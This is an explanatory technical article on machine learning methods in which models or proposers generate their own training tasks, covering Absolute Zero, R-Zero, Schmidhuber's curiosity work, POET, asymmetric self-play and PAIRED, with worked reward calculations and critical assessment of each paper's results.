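# Models that propose their own training tasks and curricula

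## Why a model would write its own training tasks

Most machine learning trains a model on problems that people have collected and paired with correct answers. In a smaller group of methods, the model, or a second model trained alongside it, also produces the problems. The tasks change as the learner changes. A sequence of tasks generated this way during training is called a self-proposed curriculum. For example, POET, a system for simulated walkers, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write short code puzzles and trained the same model to solve them.

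### Learning from eight attempts

Most of the recent cases use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When an automatic check of the final answer does the scoring, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It ignores the reasoning, so the training set needs only questions and answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, also needs a person or a stronger model to write out the reasoning.

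Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a word problem whose answer is 42. Language models pick each word partly at random, so the attempts differ. The checker compares each final number with 42, and three match. The solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts at one task that succeed, is 3/8, or 0.375.

A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns these scores into a training signal by comparing each attempt with the rest of its group. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, give the formula:

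advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The update makes the words of the three correct attempts more probable and the words of the five wrong ones less probable. If one of the three contained two mistakes that cancelled out, it would also get +1.29, because the checker checks only the last line.

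If all eight attempts succeed, the mean is 1, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Eight failures give the same result with a mean of 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The only part of the update left is a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, so the task uses computing time but the model learns nothing from it. Some methods, including that of Zhao and colleagues, subtract an average taken over a larger mixed batch. Eight failures can then all get the same negative advantage, but this still doesn't favor any attempt over another.

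A task is trivial if the solver already solves it every time, and unsolvable if no attempt can succeed because the task is impossible, ill-posed or paired with a wrong answer. Eight attempts aren't enough to identify either kind with certainty, because the measured solve rate, p-hat, may differ from the true rate, p. A solver with a one in ten chance of success on each attempt will still fail all eight about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power), so a very hard task can have the same measured solve rate of zero as an unsolvable one.

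### Why not go on using human-written problems

To keep learning, a model needs a steady supply of tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails at its current ability. These tasks usually come from curated problem sets. Zhao and colleagues compare their models with others trained on 2,000 to 484,000 such problems. Huang and colleagues call the human labour behind these sets "costly, labor-intensive, and difficult to scale". That is plausible, but neither paper estimates the cost, so the cost argument is more an assertion than a finding.

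A fixed set of training problems can become less useful as the model improves. A problem that the model solves 40% of the time at the start of training may be trivial by the end, when the model solves it every time. Test scores give a rough idea of how poorly a problem set can fit a model. Before any extra training, one small base model that Huang and colleagues used correctly answered 87.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 6.7% of those from a 2024 American contest for strong high-school students. That model has little left to learn from most of GSM8K, and most of the contest questions are too hard for it.

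Zhao and colleagues add a more speculative reason, which is that tasks written by people may teach AI systems little if those systems come to exceed human ability. They present this as hypothetical, and the models in their experiments are far from that point. Even the shortage of human-written problems seems to be more a prediction than a current constraint at this scale. When Huang and colleagues trained the same model separately on human-written and self-proposed problems, the human-written set gave the higher score on six of ten benchmarks. The margins were mostly small, though, which favors self-proposed problems because nobody had to write them.

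### Proposer and solver

Two roles recur in these methods. The proposer invents training tasks, and the solver attempts them and learns from the outcome. Some papers call the proposer the challenger, teacher, adversary or Alice. The solver earns its reward by being right. The proposer usually earns a difficulty reward, which is computed from the solve rate and is highest for tasks the solver gets right only some of the time.

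One model can both propose tasks and solve them. In Absolute Zero, the prompt sets the model's role, and training in either role updates the same weights. R-Zero also starts from one base model but copies it into a proposer and a solver, then trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns.

Huang and colleagues tried both arrangements. Their two-model version improved for three rounds before it declined, while the single-model version peaked after the first. They suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it sets and answers its own questions. This may not apply to Absolute Zero, where the Python interpreter supplies the answers. R-Zero has no outside source of answers. It treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct (a pseudo-label), so any bias in the model affects both the questions and the answer key.

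### Four demands on a proposed task

Whatever the arrangement, a proposed task has to meet four demands before it is any use.

A training task has to be valid, meaning well formed and possible to solve. "What is the largest even number?" is grammatical but has no answer. For code, running the program to see whether it crashes is a partial check of validity.

A proposed task has to be checkable. "Which proof of Pythagoras' theorem is the most elegant?" is a sensible question, but no program can score the reply. The checker, which decides whether a task is valid and an answer correct, may be a code executor, a proof assistant (software that verifies formal proofs line by line), a source document or a vote among the solver's own answers. Some of these are far more trustworthy than others. Checkability also limits what a proposer may ask. Zhao and colleagues, for example, run each proposed program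 twice and discard it if the outputs differ, because a program with random output has no single right answer.

A training task has to be the right difficulty for the current solver. Adding 2 and 2 is too easy, and factoring a 600-digit number is too hard, even though the answer would be easy to check by multiplication.

A new task also has to differ from earlier ones. A proposer that finds one good problem, such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100, can go on to 101, 102 and 103. Each version is valid, checkable and, for a while, about as hard as the last, but the solver learns only one trick. Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and prompts it to write different ones. R-Zero reduces the reward for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.

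The four demands interfere with each other. Pushing for difficulty tends to damage validity, because the quickest way to write a question that a solver often gets wrong is to pose it badly. Huang and colleagues observe that when the solver's answers vary widely, the question is often ambiguous or ill-posed. The cases that follow are best read by asking which checks enforce these demands and which demand fails first.

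### What "zero data" means

Papers in this field advertise training from "zero data", which means only that the reinforcement stage uses no human-made problem set. "Zero" earlier referred to models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without first imitating worked reasoning. Those models still needed curated questions and answers.

Training on self-proposed tasks still relies on a great deal of human material. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned from an enormous body of human text and code. On HumanEval+, a standard test of writing short programs, one of their models scored 80.5% before it had proposed any tasks and 83.5% afterwards. Its average on mathematics tests rose much more, from 23.9 to 39.1, but the initial 23.9 also came from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also chose the types of puzzle, wrote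 the prompts and supplied one seed example, a function that returns its input unchanged, though they say the method could work without it.

R-Zero prompts its proposer to act as an expert setter of competition mathematics problems, draw on listed fields from algebra to calculus, avoid famous contest problems, and aim for a difficulty that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could manage. These instructions contain human knowledge about what a good problem looks like, and a model without pretraining could not follow them. "No curated problem set" would be a fairer label than "zero data", and it is still a substantial claim.

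### Schmidhuber's early proposals

Researchers wanted machines that set their own problems long before language models existed. In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) divide science into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and regard the first as arguably just the standard problem of computer science. Schmidhuber published his first design for a system that comes up with its own questions in 1990. It had two neural networks, a controller that acted in an environment and a world model that predicted what would happen. The controller's reward was the world model's error, so it gained most from actions whose outcomes the world model got wrong.

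Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, described the flaw in rewarding an agent for its world model's prediction error. If the environment is random or too complex for the model, the error stays high forever. An agent watching white noise on a television keeps collecting reward while learning nothing.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded exploration for the expected improvement in a world model's predictions, rather than for their error. Exploring what is already fully known or purely random then earns no reward. He tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, and the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Although this was a toy experiment, Schmidhuber claims that the principle applies wherever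 the task is to select training examples for any kind of learning system.

A task's solve rate doesn't show whether a solver can improve by training on it. If a solver has to guess a hidden coin toss, about half of its guesses will be right, however much it trains. A difficulty reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half treats the coin toss as an ideal task, while a reward for improvement gives it nothing. A task like this is degenerate, meaning that it earns the proposer reward or passes its filters but teaches the solver nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe their proposer's reward as a measure of how much the model should improve by training on a task, yet they calculate it from the solve rate alone, presumably because measuring improvement would require training on each task and then testing again, whereas a solve rate takes only a handful of attempts.

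In 1997 Schmidhuber moved from systems that predict sensory inputs to one that asks arbitrary questions. Two modules designed small computational experiments together and bet on yes-or-no outcomes, so each module both proposed tasks and solved them. They might bet, for instance, on whether a storage cell would hold the value 5 when a given program stopped. The winner gained 1 and the loser lost 1, and either could decline a bet. Neither could expect to gain from a question if they agreed on the answer or if neither could answer it reliably.

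*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) is the proposal closest to present practice. A program searches through pairs, each made up of a new task and a modification of the current solver, and accepts the first pair that demonstrably meets three conditions: the old solver cannot do the new task, the modified solver can, and the modified solver can still do every task accepted before. Each task must come with a procedure for deciding whether it has been solved, so solutions can be checked. Impossible tasks never enter the collection because the system has to solve a task before adding it. A trivial task, such as copying an input to an output, can be accepted once, but it becomes "boring" and is no longer accepted as soon as the solver's existing skills cover it.

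Absolute Zero and R-Zero replace this demonstration with a sample of attempts, and neither checks during training that the model has kept its earlier skills. They scale better because they avoid re-testing old skills, which takes up much of PowerPlay's search time.

Schmidhuber listed weaknesses of his own scheme. It is greedy, always taking the task that is quickest to find and validate, so a run of easy tasks may keep it from reaching hard ones. Its self-generated tasks are also not guaranteed to help it solve external ones. One can always construct external tasks that gain nothing from them, or on which the acquired skills slow the search down. He asked for theory and experiments to establish when self-generated tasks do speed up the solution of external ones.

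## POET: obstacle courses that evolve together with the agents that cross them

PowerPlay extends a single solver by one task at a time. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2019), kept up to 20 tasks active at once, each an obstacle course for a simulated walker. It trained a separate solver (an "agent") on each course and copied an agent to another course whenever the copy did better than the agent already there.

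POET creates each new course by randomly changing a short list of numbers, without a proposer model, and a few filters discard the unsuitable ones. It kept tasks within a band of acceptable difficulty and favored unfamiliar ones about six years before language models began writing their own tasks.

### The walker and its courses

Each agent is a small neural network, with fewer than 3,000 weights, that drives a two-legged walker through a two-dimensional world. At every time step, the network receives 10 distance readings of the terrain ahead and 14 values describing the walker's posture and motion. It outputs four numbers, one for each hip and knee motor.

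The simulator scores each time step as follows:

score = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor effort

A walker that falls loses 100 points, and the attempt ends. Otherwise the attempt ends when the walker reaches the finish line or after 2,000 time steps. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the finish line with at least 230 points, which in their experience meant that it walked reasonably efficiently.

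A course is a list of parameters: the ranges of stump height, gap width, and stair height, the number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. The simulator draws the obstacles at random from these ranges. POET stores the random seed with the parameters, so the course is the same every time.

### One pass through the algorithm

POET starts with a single flat course and an agent with random weights. In each iteration every agent gets one training step on its own course. The method, evolution strategies (ES), makes 512 copies of the agent's weights, adds different random noise to each copy, and runs them all on the course. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

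new weights = old weights + α × (1 / nσ) × sum over all copies of (score × noise)

Here n is the number of copies, σ the size of the noise and α the learning rate. If the copies that happened to lift their knees scored higher, the update makes the agent lift its knees a little more.

At regular intervals POET also creates new courses. A course can become a parent once its agent scores at least 200 on it. POET picks eligible parents at random and changes some of their parameters by a fixed step, for instance 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width, until it has 512 children. Each child comes with a copy of its parent's agent. POET runs that agent on the new course and keeps the course only if the score lies between 50 and 300, a test called the minimal criterion.

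| Agent's score on a course | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | A new course is too hard, and POET discards it |
| 50 to 300 | A new course may join the population |
| Above 300 | A new course is too easy, and POET discards it |
| 200 or more | An existing course may have offspring |
| 230 or more, at the finish line | The course counts as solved |

The minimal criterion comes from earlier work by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, who evolved mazes alongside maze solvers. A maze could reproduce if at least one solver got through it, and a solver could reproduce if it got through at least one maze. That rule excludes any maze slightly beyond all current solvers. POET's lower limit of 50 admits such tasks, in the hope that agents can solve them after some training.

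POET then ranks the surviving children by novelty. A child's novelty is the average distance from its parameter list, treated as a point in space, to those of the five nearest courses, past or present. (This follows the paper's supplement and pseudocode. The main text instead gives priority to the lowest-scoring children.) Before admitting a child, POET tests all the other agents on it and applies the minimal criterion again, in case one of them finds the course too easy. When the population exceeds its limit, POET archives the oldest courses.

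In the remaining step, transfer, POET regularly tests every other agent on each course, first as it is and then after one ES step on that course. If the best of these candidates outscores the course's current agent, POET replaces that agent with a copy of the candidate.

These filters don't guarantee that a course can be completed. Most of the score comes from distance, so POET could admit a course where a walker collects 50 points before reaching a gap that no walker could jump. Such a course does limited harm, because an agent stuck at the gap is unlikely to reach 200 points. The course therefore probably has no offspring, and it eventually leaves the population as the oldest member.

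### How a course with stumps improved a flat one

In one run, the agent on the first, flat course learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. This gait was good enough for flat ground, and further small changes did not improve it.

By iteration 400, POET had created a child of this course with small stumps. The child's agent inherited the crouching gait and often stumbled. Over several hundred more iterations, it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. In a transfer test at iteration 1,175, it also did better on the flat course than the agent there, so POET replaced that agent with a copy of it.

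To see what would have happened without transfer, Wang and colleagues trained the crouching agent on flat ground for 3,000 iterations. It kept crouching and scored 309, while the agent that had learned to stand among the stumps scored 349 after the same amount of training. Training on the harder task had produced a skill that training on the easier one could not, and a curriculum running only from easy to hard would have missed it. This is a single example, which the researchers chose because it was interesting.

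### Training on the hard courses directly

In broader experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by running ES from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved, five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps. POET's agents had scored above 230 on these courses. The best scores from direct training were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. The directly trained walkers typically went as far as the first serious obstacle and stood still until time ran out, because this avoided the 100-point penalty for falling.

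A stronger control used a curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the obstacle parameters step by step towards one of POET's solved courses, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. Each attempt had as many ES steps as POET had spent on that course and its direct ancestors. The researchers graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard "hardcore" version of the walker benchmark are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Courses meeting one condition were "challenging", two "very challenging", and all three "extremely challenging".

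The control made five attempts at each of 18 target courses, six from each of three POET runs. It often solved the challenging courses but failed to match POET at the two higher levels of difficulty. POET needed an average of 638 iterations to solve a challenging course after creating it, and 2,178 for an extremely challenging one.

The choice of targets favours POET in both comparisons, because POET had already solved all of them. The experiments don't test POET on hard courses that someone else picked in advance. Wang and colleagues accept that some after-the-fact selection is unavoidable with an algorithm that has no fixed goal, and that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular course. The results support the narrower claim that an optimiser can solve a hard course by an indirect route even when it fails from scratch or along a single straight path.

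POET's success seems to depend on transfer. In each of three runs, 49% to 54% of roughly 19,000 replacement attempts installed a different agent. This is weak evidence by itself, because a lucky score can make a worse agent look better. More convincingly, in a control without transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging courses and covered significantly less of the range of possible courses.

### What Enhanced POET changed

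A year later, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) improved the algorithm's measure of novelty and reduced the computation needed for transfer. It also introduced a richer kind of terrain and a way to measure progress.

The original novelty measure compared stump heights and gap widths, so anyone applying POET to a different kind of task would have had to design a new one. Its replacement, PATA-EC (Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization), compares courses by how agents rank on them, not by their physical features. POET runs every current and archived agent on each course. It clips very low and very high scores, so that differences between two clear failures or two easy successes don't matter, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5.

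Suppose agents A, B and C are tested on two courses, and C walks with one leg raised. On flat ground this wastes energy, so the order from best to worst is A, B, C and the ranks are (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course with stumps the raised leg clears the obstacles, and the ranks become (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the agents also rank A, B, C on a third course, its distance from the flat course is zero, even if it looks nothing like flat ground.

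By this standard, adding the numbers from 1 to 101 is not a new task after adding those from 1 to 100, provided that the solvers rank in the same order on both. The measure needs a population of solvers, because with only one, as in Absolute Zero or R-Zero, there is no ranking to compare.

On the original terrain, the new, more general measure led to courses as varied and as difficult as the hand-designed one did, but it took 82.4% more ES steps.

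A stricter transfer test reduced the computation POET needed. An incoming agent now had to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores both before and after one training step, and POET skipped the training step for agents that failed the first test. The share of successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22%, while POET solved the same proportion of extremely challenging courses with 79.7% of the original version's computation. Many of the original version's transfers were therefore probably due to noise in the scores.

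The researchers replaced the fixed list of obstacle types with a second small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the terrain there. The network starts out simple and produces flat or sloping ground. As mutations add units and connections, the terrain becomes more intricate. In principle, the network can produce any terrain at any level of detail.

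ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, measures progress. A new course counts only if it passes the minimal criterion against every agent from the whole run and POET later solves it. The first condition excludes courses that old agents already find easy.

### Results, and what limited the original

With the original terrain, the ANNECS count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, almost linearly but slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The algorithm and the terrain both differed in this comparison, so it can't fully separate their effects. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old terrain, whose few obstacle types could support only a limited number of different courses. That is plausible, since every parameter had a maximum value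 and the 2019 paper had already predicted that POET could "max out" the difficulty.

A repeat of the earlier control experiments used 15 courses taken from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. This time the controls used both ES and Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One control trained directly on the target course, and another scaled the terrain up from flat in steps of 2%. Given the same amount of simulated experience, both could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on late ones.

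Wang and colleagues attribute the slight slowdown after 30,000 iterations to harder courses taking longer to learn, while *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) attributes it to the size of the agent's network. In that paper's rerun of Enhanced POET, the count rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations when agents had a fixed network of the original size. The better of two versions whose networks could grow new connections kept a steady pace but needed more computation. By this explanation, a bigger fixed network would only postpone the stagnation.

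### Was POET open-ended?

Wang and colleagues described open-endedness as a process that produces and solves increasingly diverse and complex challenges without bound. Artificial life researchers had used the term for decades, with biological evolution as the main example, and they still disagree about how to define it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) distinguishes definitions based on variety from those based on complexity but does not settle the dispute.

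Some recent definitions of open-endedness depend on an observer. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines a process as open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer considers new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) requires a system to be both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict its later products from its earlier ones. It is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something less predictable always lies further ahead. It is learnable if seeing more of its past makes any given later product easier to predict. Schmidhuber's example of white noise on a television fails the novelty test, because nothing less predictable follows once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise.

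In Hughes and colleagues' terms, POET is finitely open-ended, or open-ended up to some time horizon. They say that its mutations supply novelty, and that the courses are learnable because each one differs only slightly from its parent. They expect POET to plateau when an agent can solve every terrain that the encoding allows.

The richer terrain of Enhanced POET raised one limit and left others in place. The walker's body never changed, so some gaps would always be too wide for it. The simulator's laws were also fixed, as was the scoring rule, so every task POET invented was to walk from left to right. In 2019 the researchers named the fixed body as a constraint and suggested evolving it, which *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) did with POET. The 2020 paper concedes that a time will come when "nothing more can be invented that is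 physically possible to traverse". It claims that the algorithm itself has no bound and that the limits come from the world it runs in. No experiment in a finite world can settle that, and counts that rose over 60,000 iterations could still level off later.

The ANNECS score is also flawed as evidence because it can keep rising without any gain in general ability. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) gives the example of a learner that meets endless variations on a maze and struggles with each before solving it. The same could happen with obstacle courses. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), whose environments are programs written by language models, adds a requirement that a model judge each new task interesting.

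### Specialists, easy starts and cheaper methods

The agents did not become more general. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of an Enhanced POET run on all 80, most did well only on or near their own course. They had limited success even on courses created before theirs, which were often easier. PowerPlay, by contrast, would have rejected any new skill that made the solver lose an old one.

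Later work also raises the question of how much a complicated curriculum helps. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. POET was not among them, and no method was best everywhere. One robot, trained on random terrain over the full range of difficulty, succeeded on 34.9% of moderately difficult test levels. Training only on easy random terrain raised this to 61.6%, practically the same as the 62.3% from a curriculum that adjusted difficulty to the robot's success. On unfamiliar types of terrain, the adaptive curriculum was ahead by 45.8% to 38.6%. Neither POET paper tested simple training on many easy courses. However, their curriculum controls began on flat ground and still failed on the hardest courses, so an easy start is unlikely to explain all of POET's results.

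ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), needed much less computation than POET. It also mutates courses but trains a single agent on one GPU, and it produced and solved walker courses of comparable difficulty in about 2 billion time steps. The paper gives this as under 0.05% of POET's total in one place and under 0.5% in another. POET's published settings imply up to about 500 billion steps for training alone, which fits the larger figure. ACCEL's agent succeeded on 12% of newly sampled extremely challenging courses and rarely solved the specific courses that POET's specialists had solved. Each specialist had practised on one fixed layout, so its success may not carry over to a new layout with the same parameters.

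ACCEL also drops the hand-set range of 50 to 300, which makes sense only for this walker and its scoring rule. It instead selects courses by estimated regret, how much better a reference agent would do on a course than the learner.

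## Maze builders that learn to avoid impossible mazes

Two years before POET, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) tried a different safeguard against impossible tasks in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, requiring the proposer to perform each task itself before the solver attempts it.

### Alice acts, and Bob undoes or repeats it

In asymmetric self-play, two neural networks take turns controlling the same body. The proposer, Alice, acts for a while and then hands over control with a "stop" action. In a reversible environment, the solver, Bob, must return everything to the state in which Alice started. In an environment that the researchers can reset, Bob begins from Alice's starting state and must reach the state in which she stopped. If Alice opened a door, Bob has to close it in the first case and open it in the second.

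Both rewards depend on time:

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice took, t_B is the number Bob took, and γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn.

Suppose the episode limit is 80 steps, ignoring γ, and Alice performs a 10-step task. If Bob also needs 10 steps, Alice gets no reward. If Bob fails, t_B is the remaining 70 steps and Alice's reward is 60. If Alice instead spends 30 steps on a task that Bob fails, t_B is 50 and her reward is only 20. When Bob fails, each extra step Alice takes lowers her reward by two, because it raises t_A by one and lowers t_B by one. Her reward is therefore highest for the quickest task that Bob still fails. Once Bob can do that task as fast as Alice, she gets no reward for it and has to find another.

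In the repeat version, Alice has just shown that the task is possible, but the undo version doesn't guarantee this if some actions are hard to reverse. One test environment was a valley in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out. Rolling down is far easier than climbing, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version there.

They also argue that, in a small deterministic world, this game teaches Bob the fastest route between any two states. If neither player can improve while the other stays the same, Alice must be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve by taking a faster route. If there were a task Alice never set on which Bob didn't take the fastest route, she could earn a reward by setting it and taking that route herself. But Alice can't improve, so no such task exists.

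The argument does not hold for neural networks that learn in small steps. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly swam in one direction, so Bob mostly learned to go that way. Alice's reward favours the single hardest task for Bob and does not reward covering the range of hard tasks. The paper suggests training several Alices and forcing them to differ.

The curriculum grew harder over time. In a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks with one object, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one. Practice against Alice reduced the number of episodes Bob needed to learn a separate target task, reaching a flag behind the door in the dark. That count excludes self-play episodes because they need no external reward. The benefit depended on how closely the self-play resembled the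 target task. When only 30% of self-play episodes started in the dark, the undo version worked well and the repeat version did poorly.

### Why a purely adversarial proposer builds impossible mazes

Alice can only set tasks by acting within an existing world. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a proposer that builds the world itself. The developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm chooses them to suit the solver.

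Their main environment is a maze on a grid of 13 × 13 free squares. The proposer, a neural network, places the solver, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The solver sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the maze. If it reaches the goal at step M, with a limit of T steps, it receives

reward = 1 − 0.9 × M / T

and otherwise it receives 0.

The simplest way to train such a proposer is to reward it with the negative of the solver's average reward, a scheme called minimax. The proposer's highest possible reward is then 0, which it gets when the solver never reaches the goal. A hard but solvable maze gives 0 only until the solver learns it, whereas an impossible maze gives 0 forever. Impossible mazes are also easy to build, since two blocks are enough to seal off a goal in a corner, but the solver learns nothing from them.

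### Regret, with numbers

The solution of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The paper calls the solver the protagonist and the second agent the antagonist, which serves as the reference agent. The proposer's reward is the solver's regret:

regret = reference agent's reward − solver's reward

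Both agents attempt each maze several times, and PAIRED calculates regret by subtracting the solver's average reward from the reference agent's best reward. The reference agent also learns to increase the regret, while the solver learns to reduce it.

Here is how four mazes would score with a limit of 250 steps, leaving out the discount that PAIRED applies to later rewards:

| Maze | Solver's reward | Reference agent's reward | Minimax pays the proposer | PAIRED pays the proposer |
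|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: both agents reach the goal in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
| Useful: only the reference agent succeeds, in 50 steps | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Useful but harder: only the reference agent succeeds, in 100 steps | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Impossible: blocks seal off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax gives the proposer the same reward for the last three mazes, while PAIRED gives no reward for the impossible one. Of the two useful mazes, PAIRED gives a higher reward for the easier one because the reference agent finishes it sooner. As with Alice, the task with the highest reward is the easiest one that the solver still fails. When the solver learns the 50-step maze, the regret on it falls towards zero and the proposer has to look for harder mazes.

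### PAIRED against random and minimax mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with minimax and with domain randomization, which places everything at random. PAIRED's mazes had short routes and few blocks at first, then longer routes and more blocks as training went on. Its solvers learned to complete mazes with longer routes than solvers trained with either alternative could. Minimax solvers did about as well as solvers trained on random mazes.

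The researchers then tested the solvers, without further training, on mazes that a person had designed. On a labyrinth, PAIRED's solvers reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax solvers in 10% and random-maze solvers in 0%. On another large maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each rate is based on five training runs with ten trials each, so 18% is nine successes out of 50. PAIRED's solvers clearly did best on these hard mazes, but they still failed most trials. All three methods did well on easy layouts, though minimax was significantly worse on a grid with 50 blocks.

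Minimax failed more clearly in a test outside mazes, where the proposer applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers raised the limit on these forces over 300 training iterations. Once the limit reached its maximum, the minimax proposer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's proposer kept the task feasible.

The paper also tests a minimax version with populations of proposers and solvers, which is its closest approximation to POET. This version did no better than random mazes, but it is a weak stand-in because it lacks POET's filter for discarding courses that are too hard.

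### Does regret guarantee solvable mazes?

The argument for PAIRED assumes that every agent gets the same score in an impossible maze. This holds in the maze environment, where failure always scores 0. It wouldn't hold for POET's walker, which earns points for distance. On a course with an uncrossable gap, a reference agent that got closer to the gap than the solver would still produce regret, and the proposer would be rewarded for it.

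The proposer also has to come across some solvable mazes on which the reference agent beats the solver. An early version of the proposer filled in the grid square by square, and its solvers completed routes of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the final design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained proposer's mazes were mostly impossible, so both agents would have scored 0 on them, leaving the proposer no regret signal to learn from.

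The reference agent must also be capable enough, because a solvable maze that neither agent can solve has a regret of 0, the same as an impossible maze. To keep a weak reference agent from limiting the curriculum, the researchers tried choosing the reference agent from a population, or using whichever of two agents was currently better. Both variants did worse than the original.

Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium. If the proposer and the reference agent jointly respond to the solver as well as possible, and the solver can't do better against them, the solver's policy minimises its worst-case regret. If the proposer and the reference agent don't coordinate, equilibrium guarantees only that the solver does at least as well as the reference agent on every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the reference agent is poor. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents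 may not converge.

Another theorem gives conditions under which minimising worst-case regret produces a solver that succeeds on every solvable maze. Some policy must be able to do so, and the rewards for success must differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem doesn't cover the mazes in the experiments because the second condition fails. Their rewards for success range from 0.1, on the last permitted step, to nearly 1, while the gap between the worst success and failure is only 0.1. Impossible versions of these mazes still give the proposer no reward.

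### Estimates of regret that favour easy levels

Training a reference agent is slow. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAIRED took about 23.5 hours on mazes, while Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which samples random mazes and trains repeatedly on the high-scoring ones, took under 7. PLR has no reference agent and, like ACCEL, estimates regret from the solver's own record. Such methods need an estimate because the best possible policy is unknown in complex environments (*TRACED*, 2025).

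One common estimate of regret, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), is the highest return the solver has achieved on a level minus the return predicted by its value network, a learned predictor of future reward. Suppose the solver completes a level every time with a return of 0.9, the best possible, but the network predicts 0.6. MaxMC gives the level 0.3, although its true regret is 0. On a solvable level that the solver has never completed, the highest return achieved is 0, so MaxMC gives at most 0 when the true regret might be 0.9. Another estimate, Positive Value Loss, averages the amounts by which attempts went better than predicted.

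Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates, MaxMC and Positive Value Loss, on a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles. They used 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate, but not with whether the robot solved a level only sometimes. Positive Value Loss did a little better but was very noisy.

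Those correlations are modest, but the levels that the methods stored for training are stronger evidence. On average, the agents already solved 84% to 97% of their attempts at these levels, depending on the method and estimate, so most of the practice went into trivial tasks. Rutherford and colleagues suspect this happens because the value network predicts poorly when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

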